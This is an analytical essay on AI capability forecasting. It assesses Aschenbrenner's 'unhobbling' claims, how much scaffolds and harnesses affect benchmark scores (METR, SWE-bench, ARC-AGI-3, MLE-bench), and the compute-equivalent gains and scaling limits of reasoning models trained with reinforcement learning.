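Later evidence gives some support to the size of the estimate. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* concludes from Jones and a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson that 1 OOM of inference compute often improves performance as much as 0.5 to 1 OOM of pretraining. At those rates, 4 OOMs of inference compute would be worth 2 to 4 OOMs of pretraining, and Aschenbrenner's estimate of 3 is in the middle of that range. Forethought limits the claim to current margins, so the rate may not hold through a 10,000-fold increase. The estimate is a reasonable guess for tasks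 on which models can keep making progress, but much weaker for open-ended work.

Price was not the main obstacle. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens at launch. By Aschenbrenner's conversion, three months of thinking is about 3 million tokens, which would have cost about $180, excluding the cost of reprocessing earlier text. That is far less than three months' salary, but it recurs with every new project, unlike the developer's one-time cost of training.

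### A better model or a different product

Unhobbling has two roles in this argument. In the test-time calculation, it counts as added capability, which more training could also supply. If the gain were 2 orders of magnitude instead of 3, another year of growth in effective compute would make up the difference.

Unhobbling also changes what kind of product AI is. Aschenbrenner warns readers not to picture the AI of 2027 as ChatGPT with a much smarter model. A chatbot can't take over a job if it has no access to the company's files and forgets a project overnight, however much it knows. Unhobbling supplies the abilities the job requires, so the remote worker can't arrive until the last of them does, even if all 5 OOMs of effective compute arrive on time. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that unhobbling may not go far enough, which would leave "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers".

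A drop-in remote worker could also arrive with little economic warning. Companies need time to rebuild their workflows around a chatbot or a half-reliable agent, but a drop-in worker would require much less rebuilding. Aschenbrenner thinks it may arrive before companies have made full use of earlier models, so economic value could jump. If so, modest returns from today's AI would be poor evidence that the drop-in worker is far away.

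He doesn't expect the pace to last. In an addendum to the chapter, he estimates that effective compute will grow by more than 10 OOMs this decade, compared with 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade for Moore's law in its best years. Much of this growth can happen only once. Spending can't repeat its rise from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, developers can specialise chips for AI only so far, and most of the available talent will already be working on the problem. He describes unhobblings as "likely finite" too, which makes them look more like one-off gains than a permanent growth rate. He thinks the most likely time for AGI is late this decade, but if the current growth doesn't produce it within five to ten years, it may be a long way off.

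### Whether the limits are really removable

Critics object to measuring unhobbling in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Analysts can count the computations in a training run, but compute-equivalent gains vary greatly between benchmarks. There is also little reason to assume that better prompts and scaffolds will keep multiplying performance.

This objection doesn't affect the sum of 3 to 6 OOMs, because Aschenbrenner leaves unhobbling out of it. It is a bigger problem for the step from a smarter model to a coworker, where the argument's only numbers come from the Hex calculation. METR's results with a single base model show that the gains from unhobbling are real, but these gains are measured too poorly for anyone to calculate how much unhobbling is left or how long it will take.

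Other sceptics thought the gap between chatbot and agent would be hard to close. Context windows were already long in 2024, but models still lost track of what they were doing, and Devin didn't work very well. In their view, a plan to let models work coherently through millions of tokens mostly restates the problem. Aschenbrenner briefly suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to notice errors, make plans and search for solutions.

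The guess soon looked better than the sceptics expected. Three months after the essay, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained in roughly this way, and the model's results improved with more thinking time. This answered part of the objection, but it didn't show that the same training would keep a model working towards its goal through a month-long project with no known answers to check against.

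Kannegieter objected more fundamentally that there was no ability to unlock. Giving a model internet access doesn't teach it which source to trust, and chain of thought helps only if the model asks the right intermediate questions and answers each correctly. Both techniques therefore require the reasoning they are supposed to bring out. As evidence that models couldn't reason, he pointed out that those trained on "A is B" often failed to infer "B is A", and that GPT-4 never got more than 10% of arithmetic problems right once the numbers had five digits. On ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the best score in July 2024 was 43%, compared with a human average of 84%.

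The logic is sound, because unhobbling can't release an ability that a model doesn't have, but the evidence is out of date. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 87.5% on the ARC puzzles, above the human average. The score doesn't show what happens inside the model, but ARC no longer supports the claim that models can't solve novel puzzles.

His argument about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models produce, still applies to long projects. An AI researcher that invents a result and then builds on it will soon be useless. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes will complete a 100-step project without an error only about 37% of the time. More thinking time makes an error-free result less likely unless the model can also find and correct its errors, so the value of a million tokens depends heavily on that skill. Kannegieter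 notes that the word "hallucination" appears only once in the essay's 165 pages.

Aschenbrenner and Kannegieter agree that training data could run out. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a large public copy of the web contains about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. Repeating the data helps only up to a point. Aschenbrenner admits that progress would level off without a new method, but he expects one, partly because people learn much more from a textbook by working through its problems than by skimming it. Kannegieter describes this expectation as faith that researchers will find a solution. If pretraining stalled, unhobbling could continue for a while, but it would have fewer new abilities to bring out.

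### The five limits in October 2026

The forecast has almost 15 months left to run, but early reviews of its numbers have been fairly favorable. Delisle (2025), in *A One-Year Retrospective*, checked the essay's estimates against public data through June 2025 and found they mostly held up. He called his analysis noisy and asked others to challenge several parts, including the one on unhobbling. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade. Harris (2026), in *How did Leo do*, also checked the main claims, but Anthropic's model Claude did most of the analysis, so this review adds little independent evidence. All three reviews cover much more than unhobbling, and accurate predictions about spending or computing clusters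 don't show that the remote worker is on schedule.

Developers have removed one of the five limits, **little thinking before speaking**, more clearly than the others. Reasoning models now work through a problem before they answer, and users can often choose how much thinking to pay for.

Models are also much less limited to **short exchanges**. Since GPT-5, the time horizons of the best models have risen from about two hours to 16 hours, the limit of METR's reliable range. Sixteen hours of human work is about 96,000 tokens on Aschenbrenner's conversion, so task difficulty has risen by nearly 3 of his 4 OOMs. This comparison favors the models, because the time horizons require success only half the time and a company would want an employee to succeed much more often.

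Developers have largely solved basic computer use. Several sell models that look at screenshots and send mouse clicks and keystrokes, and coding agents can edit files and run programs directly. To do a remote worker's job, a model must also pick the right document from a dozen open ones and check with a colleague when necessary before sending an email.

The **lack of knowledge about the user's work** is a harder limit to judge. A model can now read a company's code, documents and messages if someone gives it access, which is most of what Aschenbrenner meant by onboarding. But as Kannegieter points out, experts often know things they have never written down, and some couldn't explain them if they tried. A longer context window doesn't help with this unwritten knowledge. New employees pick up much of it by watching colleagues and making mistakes.

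Models have made the least certain progress on **long-term memory**. Chatbots can save notes about a user and look up earlier conversations, and a scaffold can keep files for a model to reread. In 2024, Aschenbrenner pointed out that people turn what they have just read into lasting skill through practice, and that models had no equivalent way to move lessons from the context window into their weights. Notes preserve facts and instructions well, but forecasters disagree about whether notes can replace learning through practice.

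## Scaffolds and tools: gains that later models absorb

Every agent, including the remote worker Aschenbrenner imagined, depends on a scaffold to open files and run programs. Scaffolds are the easiest form of unhobbling to study, because researchers can keep the model fixed, change the program around it and compare the scores. Some of the gains are very large, but they may not last, because a newer model may do with a simple scaffold what an older model could do only with an elaborate one.

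### One bug, step by step

SWE-bench takes its tasks from bug reports in public Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one from SymPy, an algebra library. Its function kernS should turn text such as "(2*x)/(x-1)" into a formula, but it crashed on this input because it used a variable before giving it a value. The agent gets the bug report and the project's code, and has to edit the code to fix the bug. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that the change hasn't broken anything else.

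A run might go like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report, some instructions and a list of tools, such as a command line and a file editor.
2. The model writes a short plan (reproduce the crash, find the function, fix it) and asks for a search of the code for "kernS".
3. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.
4. The model opens the right file, finds the faulty line, requests an edit and runs the project's tests.
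5. Suppose the crash is gone but an older test now fails. The scaffold passes on the error message, and the model revises its edit.
6. Once the tests pass, the model submits its work.

All this text accumulates in the context window, and a single test run can print thousands of lines, so the scaffold also manages what stays there. It may shorten long outputs or drop the oldest messages. It may also use compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. If the scaffold drops something the model hasn't saved in a file, the model has to find it out again.

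### The same model in different scaffolds

OpenAI reported in August 2024 that GPT-4 solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of these tasks, depending on the scaffold. The lowest score came from an early retrieval-based scaffold, which finds relevant files and puts them in the prompt, and the highest came from a more elaborate one called CodeR. Epoch AI concludes that on a later version of the benchmark, the score depends as much on the scaffold as on the model's raw capabilities.

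A tenfold range between the worst and the best scaffold doesn't show how much a developer gains by improving a reasonable one. METR's tests of GPT-4, which Aschenbrenner used as evidence for unhobbling, are more informative because they started from a simple agent that worked. METR (2024) assembled 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions using the web. It then changed the model and the scaffold separately.

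| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Basic: command line and Python | 5% |
| First release | Basic | about 20% |
| June 2023 update | Basic | 30% |
| June 2023 update | More tools, and a reward model that picks the best of eight proposed actions | 38% |

The well-known rise from 5% to nearly 40% is mostly evidence about training, because about 25 of the 33 points between the base model and the best agent came from OpenAI's post-training. METR's work on the scaffold added the other 8, a difference that was not statistically significant given the margin of error of 6 points on each score. Even those 8 points didn't come purely from the scaffold, because the reward model was a copy of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on almost 9,000 human ratings of actions.

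METR also tried two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of LangChain's agent, and both did noticeably worse than its own basic scaffold, so a scaffold can evidently worsen a model's performance as well as improve it.

These numbers are rough. METR chose tasks it expected to be suitably difficult for its agents, which exaggerates the differences between them, and spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. On the other hand, it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, left many obvious techniques untried and expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

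METR wanted to estimate the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model scores in a given test set-up and what it could score with better prompting, tools or training. This gap is one reason for the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues recommended, since someone who steals a model's weights may build a better scaffold than the one its developer tested. Nobody knows what the best possible set-up would achieve, so how far the best score so far exceeds the original one gives only a lower bound on the gap.

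### Two scores for Astra

A recent example of an elicitation gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the ARC puzzles that Kannegieter cited. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Scores depend on how few moves a model needs compared with people.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores on the same day for OpenAI's flagship model, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and uses compaction when a game gets long.

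OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows the effect of these two features more clearly in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including Sol's early observations of the game. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores and sells the service that provides both settings, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

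The two headline scores for Astra come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the maximum level, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter, where the run also cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000. The gap was much larger at the low level, with scores of 17.5% and 98.0%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness. On these games, building on earlier work helped far more than thinking longer about each move.

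ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter measures a model's performance with the features its developer designed for it. But many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* identifies this error, including in TNW's own launch coverage. With the harness held fixed, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a large gain.

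The Standard scores are better for measuring how much Astra improves on Sol, while the Provider Adapter scores better show what Astra can do today. OpenAI already retained reasoning and used compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so the gap of about 36 points between the two harnesses did not reflect a new advance in September 2026. It reflected a limit in the Standard harness that users of those products no longer faced.

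### How much scaffold a strong model needs

By 2026, many research groups had built elaborate harnesses for machine-learning work, with search trees, teams of agents and memory systems. Their scores rose, but the models inside the harnesses were improving too. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) held the model, hardware and time limit fixed to isolate the harness's effect.

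Brilliantov and colleagues' main benchmark was MLE-bench, which draws on past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. An agent earns a medal if its result would have placed high enough among the human entries. The researchers first compared two ways for a model to work for six hours. In one, the model received a description of the data and replied with a complete program, which the harness ran, returning any error message. In the other, the model could read the files, run commands and test its work directly. Giving models this direct access had the largest effect of any change in the study, and even Gemma 4, the weakest model in the main comparison, benefited.

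Additional scaffolding helped little. Given 24 hours per task, GLM 5.2, a strong open-weight model, performed almost equally well under four rules for deciding which earlier solution, if any, to improve next. It did better with no outer search, working in one long session with a few simple tools. This set-up, called Malena, won medals on 59% of the tasks, 7 to 12 percentage points more than the four search rules.

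Teams of agents didn't help either. On a subset of 14 tasks, a single session won medals 56% of the time, and three parallel sessions won them 52% of the time. When the parallel sessions could message each other, the rate fell to 33%.

Brilliantov and colleagues also compared Malena with published harnesses, using several models. The table gives the share of competitions in which each set-up won a medal.

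| Model | Malena | Best competing harness |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% (Arbor) |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 47.1% (AiScientist) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% (Arbor) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | 22.2% (MLEvolve) |

The differences for DeepSeek and Gemma are within the margin of error. But MLEvolve clearly helped Gemma on a finer measure, the share of human entries that the agent beat, which was 43% with MLEvolve and 32% with Malena. Only Gemma, the weakest model, still benefited from an elaborate harness.

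Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that developers now train into their models much of what harness designers used to build by hand. The pattern fits this explanation, but the study didn't vary post-training, and the four models differ in size and in many other ways. Malena is also the researchers' own system, although they report fixing bugs in the competing harnesses and trying better settings for them.

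Later models absorbed the strategy, such as when to refine a solution and when to try something new, but they still needed access to a computer and some small aids. When Brilliantov and colleagues removed both the tool that reports the remaining time and the one for running background jobs, the medal rate fell from 59% to 51%. Removing only the background jobs did no harm, so the drop seems to have come from losing the clock. A plain session can also cost more in model use. Malena's growing history brought that cost to about $12 a run, compared with $2 for AiScientist, though renting the hardware cost more than either.

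Software engineering shows a similar change. In August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, with the best scaffold OpenAI tried. In July 2025, the SWE-bench team reported 65% for mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of just 100 lines of Python. Most of that improvement must have come from newer models, though some of the public problems may also have been in their training data. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark flawed. A study by Sghaier and colleagues, cited by Brilliantov and colleagues, provides better evidence. It held the model fixed across 35 releases of software-engineering harnesses and found no statistically significant improvement.

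### Commercial scaffolds and METR's trend

METR's time horizons would be too low if commercial scaffolds were much better than its own. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent progress in real-world ability came from Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that METR's chart leaves this out because METR uses its own scaffold, which is almost certainly worse.

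METR (2026) tested the claim. Its simpler scaffold, ReAct, has the model repeatedly take an action and see the result. Triframe, the more complicated one, has one copy of the model give strategic advice before every action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Codex resembles ReAct but has a better file editor. Claude Code can also start helper agents to search the code or plan. Both commercial scaffolds have much longer instructions than METR's, and their developers have tuned them for their own models.

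METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. It then resampled the results many times to see whether the differences were more than chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Earlier trials with a few other models hadn't shown major improvements either.

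METR also checked whether the commercial scaffolds had run out of tokens. Raising Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. METR didn't test GPT-5-Codex, which may be better adapted to Codex, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. A doubling would still matter, since it corresponds to about seven months of progress on METR's original trend.

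These results answer the criticism for METR's kind of task, in which the agent works alone. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work as they go. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help even though no user was present. A scaffold can make a programmer much more productive by making the model easier to supervise, without making the model better at working unsupervised. The essay may therefore be right about the benefit to users even though METR's time horizons are not clearly too low.

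### When a model can't take over its scaffold's work

Training doesn't always transfer a scaffold's benefit to the model. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) recorded a model working in a scaffold, trained a student model of the same size on the recordings, and tested whether the student could do as well without the scaffold.

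In the largest experiment, the harness called a model with 1.7 billion parameters 85 times on each competition mathematics problem. Some calls proposed solutions and others combined these into better ones. The harness reached 43.6% accuracy, while the student, answering in a single pass, levelled off near 36%. Training more of the student's parameters added only 2.2 points, but a student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. In experiments with much smaller models on bracket sequences and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a student of the same size also failed to catch up, even with more recordings and longer training.

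Gai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. One illustration is the problem of deciding whether any route leads from s to t on a map of one-way streets. The model only has to look up whether a street runs directly from one junction to another. The harness keeps a list of the junctions it has reached, queries the model for the streets leaving each one, and adds any new junctions to the list. It stops when it reaches t or finds no new junctions. The harness can therefore solve the whole problem using only trivial queries to the model.

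A model that answers without the harness has to do all this within a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, anything such a model can compute lies in TC⁰, a class of problems that very shallow circuits can solve. Finding out whether a route exists is among the hardest problems in another class, NL. Most computer scientists believe that

NL ⊄ TC⁰,

which means that some problems in NL are beyond such circuits. If so, no amount of training can make a model of fixed depth answer the route question correctly for maps of every size. A short chain of thought, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the map's size, doesn't help.

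The proof doesn't rule out longer chains of thought. In a separate experiment on arithmetic, a model trained to write out more steps matched and then overtook a short-chain model with a search harness. New generations of models are often larger, think for longer, or both, so they may well absorb a harness that their predecessors couldn't. This also fits the success of Malena, whose single session can run for 24 hours and contain a very long series of steps. In such cases, the model does more of the computation itself, and the user still pays for the inference compute.

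The student models were small, and the proof concerns all possible inputs, so neither result shows how large the remaining gap is for a frontier model on ordinary work. They do show that a forecaster can't assume training alone will absorb every scaffold gain.

### Counting a scaffold gain once

METR's trend already includes past improvements in scaffolding. A new scaffold may justify a further adjustment to the forecast, but its size depends on how much the scaffold still helps the next model.

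Suppose a model has a time horizon of 4 hours in a plain scaffold, and new models double that horizon every six months. A better scaffold then raises the current model's horizon to 8 hours. The table compares the case where this gain carries over to later models with the case where the next model absorbs it.

| Month (illustrative) | Plain scaffold | Better scaffold, gain lasts | Better scaffold, next model absorbs the gain |
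|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 6 | 8 hours | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| 12 | 16 hours | 32 hours | 16 hours |
| 18 | 32 hours | 64 hours | 32 hours |

In both cases, the better scaffold brings the 8-hour horizon forward by six months. But if the next model absorbs the gain, the 32-hour horizon still arrives in month 18. A forecaster who doubles every horizon on the trend will expect it in month 12, because she has counted the improvement both as a scaffold gain and as part of the next model's progress. An absorbed gain could bring the later date forward only indirectly, for example if six months of earlier access to better agents sped up AI research.

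Weak scaffolds cause a different error. If a better scaffold would have doubled every time horizon in a series, the measured trend has the right slope but is one doubling too low, and each milestone is possible six months earlier than the trend implies. If the gap shrinks as models improve, the measured slope is also too steep. Suppose the best possible horizon doubles twice in a year, from 8 to 32 hours, while the horizon measured with a weak scaffold doubles four times, from 2 to 32 hours. Extending the measured trend would then make later milestones seem closer than they are.

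Changing the scaffold partway through a series of benchmark results can also look like progress in the models. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so part of any difference between scores from before and after may come from the scaffold. SWE-bench avoids this problem in its "Bash Only" comparison by running every model in the same simple loop. But even a fixed scaffold may put some models at a disadvantage. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still in the context, so a scaffold that discards it may reduce their performance more than that of models that never relied on it.

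## Reasoning models: the largest measured case and what it cost

The hidden reasoning that a harness can keep or discard is a recent addition to language models. In 2022, users had to prompt for a chain of thought, and the model imitated the kind of explanation found in its pretraining data. Nobody had trained it to write steps that lead to correct answers. After an early mistake, it tended to continue to a wrong answer, so letting it write for longer soon stopped helping.

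OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning to improve its chain of thought. This took little extra training compute, yet o1 did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on mathematics and science benchmarks.

### How right and wrong answers teach reasoning

OpenAI has published few details of its method, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek has been more open. It trained its reasoning model R1 with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). As the research firm SemiAnalysis explains, the model makes anywhere from a few to hundreds of attempts at the same question and learns from how they compare.

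Suppose the question is a mathematics problem with a known answer, and the model makes eight attempts, each with its own chain of thought. A program gives a reward of 1 to every attempt with the right final answer and 0 to the others. GRPO then turns each reward r into a score relative to the group:

score = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right attempts score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes every token in the right attempts a little more likely and every token in the wrong ones a little less likely.

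Training doesn't grade individual steps, so a pointless detour in a correct attempt gets the same credit as the decisive idea. But over thousands of problems, habits such as checking a result or abandoning a dead end appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, and training strengthens them. These habits require more text, so the chains of thought grow longer, and the model learns to use the extra length well.

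This is an inefficient way to learn. Rob Wiblin notes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) that an attempt can run to hundreds of pages, after which the model learns only whether the answer was right. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need many problems whose answers a computer can check and that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 wrote about 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning, at a cost of around $1 million.

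### The estimate of about 10x

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning models, the same unit used in the 2023 survey. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and used the curve to estimate how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9x for o1 at high reasoning effort. Epoch AI repeated the calculation for several versions of o1 and o3 on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark and on OTIS Mock AIME, an imitation of a difficult math competition. Those gains were also on the order of 10x. Training the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute than training the models they came from.

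At the growth rates for training compute used earlier, a gain of 10x is worth one and a half to two years.

An S-shaped curve is more realistic than the survey's straight lines, because no score can exceed 100%. But it also makes the estimated gain very sensitive to small errors in high scores. On a simple curve of this type that runs from 0 to 100%, going from 90% to 95% takes almost four times as many orders of magnitude of compute as going from 50% to 55%.

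Epoch AI also had to guess which base model each reasoning model was built on. It compared o3 with GPT-4o, for example, although OpenAI may have built o3 on the newer GPT-4.1. The estimate is probably too low, because the GPT models improved through better methods as well as more compute, but the fitted curve attributes all the improvement to compute. This overstates the effect of compute and so understates how much would be needed to match o1.

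To check the result on another developer's models, Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one with some reasoning training. The gains ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of around 10x. That range is equivalent to anywhere from zero to three or four years of compute growth. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain but considers them fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on at least some benchmarks.

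### Why mathematics may flatter the gain

Several techniques in the 2023 survey had higher figures on a single benchmark, but reasoning training is more impressive because it helped on so many. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts across the benchmarks it tracks and found essentially no improvement on only about 10% of them. Most of the others showed a gain of more than 5 percentage points.

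The gain varied greatly by task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its largest thinking budget, had a compute-equivalent gain four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models barely improved at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. OpenAI reportedly found minimal improvement from o1-preview in personal writing and editing.

One likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs a clear signal. A program can check the answer to a competition problem, but it can't easily judge a short story. This doesn't explain why o1 and even the small o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which tests creative, open-ended answers. GPT-4.5 was much praised for its writing, and OpenAI probably trained it with more compute. Epoch AI concludes that it is hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a given benchmark.

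The benchmarks are also a biased sample of useful work. Most have definite, easily verified answers, and reasoning models do best on tasks of that kind. An improvement on 90% of benchmarks may therefore mean an improvement on a much smaller share of what people do at work.

Many people in the industry had hoped that the training would carry over to other tasks, because earlier post-training for following instructions had generalised surprisingly well. But Wiblin reports that as 2025 went on, models that had become much better at mathematics and programming still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told him that this had lengthened his own timelines, because it ruled out one path to very rapid progress. Wiblin expected any later improvement on such tasks to come from training on them directly.

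Models have improved somewhat since. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. In mid-2025 models finished with about $1,000, and a year later with around $10,000, but the test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. In AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of office work with thousands of messy files, the best model fully completed a task only about 3% of the time. Wiblin found no evaluation that could show whether the gap in performance between clean and messy tasks is growing or shrinking.

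A forecaster can therefore use the 10x figure for milestones that are mostly checkable work, such as writing code to a specification. For milestones that involve running a business or choosing a research direction, it is closer to a guess at the upper limit.

### Better training or longer thinking

Reasoning models improve both by reasoning better and by writing far more before answering. Analysts can partly separate these effects with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because users can switch its extended thinking on and off.

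With extended thinking off, the gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in orders of magnitude, was about half what it was with extended thinking on. Epoch AI therefore attributes roughly half the gain to reasoning training and half to longer thinking. If the total gain is 10x, each contributes about 3x, because the two factors multiply.

But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Some of the improvement that Epoch AI attributes to better training therefore also comes from longer thinking. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, used the same data to correct for this. He estimated what the reasoning model would score if it wrote no more than the older model, and attributed only the gain over the older model at that length to training.

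On the hardest MATH problems, the total improvement was 34 percentage points. Ord attributed 6 of them to better reasoning at the same length and 28 to chains of thought up to 30 times longer. Better reasoning at the same length accounted for 4 of the 49 points gained on Mock AIME and 9 of the 24 gained on GPQA Diamond. Wiblin summarises Ord's finding as more than two-thirds of the improvement coming from extra time to think.

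The two analyses also divide the gain in different units. Epoch AI uses orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, while Ord uses percentage points, which mean different things at different places on the scale. Neither analysis shows what would have happened without the training. An ordinary model in 2024 couldn't have made good use of a chain of thought 30 times longer. Reinforcement learning gave it that ability, so some of the gain attributed to longer thinking is also due to training.

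For forecasting, the more useful result in Ord's analysis is that most of the gain depended on longer thinking. Someone has to pay for that thinking every time a model answers, whereas a developer pays for training once.

### One gain or a new source of growth

If developers could keep scaling up reasoning training, more gains would follow the first 10x. Early results were encouraging. OpenAI announced o3 only three months after the preview of o1, and it was clearly better at mathematics, science and programming. Epoch AI argues that the tenfold increase in compute between the two was almost certainly in reasoning training alone. OpenAI's chart shows an early version of o1 solving about 25% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition with 10,000 times less compute than o3, which would be implausible if the chart's figures were for total compute.

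In 2025, Epoch AI asked how long such growth could last. The answer depends on how small reasoning training was to begin with, and developers had disclosed little about its scale. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used for three models, counting only reinforcement learning. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning | Share of the base model's pretraining |
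|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10²³ FLOP | less than 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | less than 10²⁰ FLOP | less than 0.01% |

Nvidia and Microsoft had first trained their models on reasoning written by other companies' models, so their low figures may be a poor guide to the compute needed to advance the frontier. R1 is a better guide because it scored about as well as o1. The largest training runs at the time used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, at least 170 times as much as R1's reinforcement learning.

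If reasoning training compute grows 10x every four months, it grows 1,000x in a year, while total training compute grows about 4x. The gap between them therefore shrinks by a factor of 250 a year, or 2.4 OOMs. From R1's level, reasoning training would catch up with total training compute in about eleven months. If it started 3 OOMs below the total, it would take fifteen months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about 4x a year.

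Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning also becomes more expensive as its share of the training cost grows. Multiplying it by ten raises the total cost by about 9% when it costs 1% as much as pretraining, but multiplies the total by 5.5 when the two cost the same.

For a while, the new reasoning techniques gave developers an unusually cheap way to improve their models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives rough figures. With $2 million spent on post-training in both cases, a developer could use the new techniques to cut pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million and get the same performance. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and still got a better model, at least for programming and search. Epoch AI did not expect this period to last much more than another year.

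Ord was more pessimistic about what would follow. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of its scores on the same mathematics competition. With 100 times more inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to about 80%. With 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. That gain was about half as large, so reinforcement learning needed roughly twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same improvement, 10,000x instead of 100x. Developers could make increases that large only while they were starting from very little reinforcement learning compute.

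Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the 10,000x is a weak estimate, because the charts contain few points and OpenAI had removed the numbers from their horizontal axes. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. In one study of smaller training runs, an improved algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO. An improvement of that size at the frontier would remove the disadvantage that Ord found, since doubling the slope turns 10,000x back into 100x. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it was a tiny part of the budget.

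### Whether the slowdown came

Epoch AI expected reasoning training to catch up with total training compute by 2026. The best public hint that this has happened is a chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, which suggested that the company had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Other leading developers haven't published comparable figures, so outsiders can't confirm how fast reasoning training has grown since.

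There is now some evidence on how much training compute should go to reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers trained small models with different shares. The best share was about 20% of total compute for a model with 50 million parameters and about 28% for one with 680 million. If anything similar holds for frontier models, a developer that has raised reinforcement learning from 1% to a quarter of its compute budget would need a larger total budget for most further growth. The tested models are hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3, though, and the best share was still rising with size.

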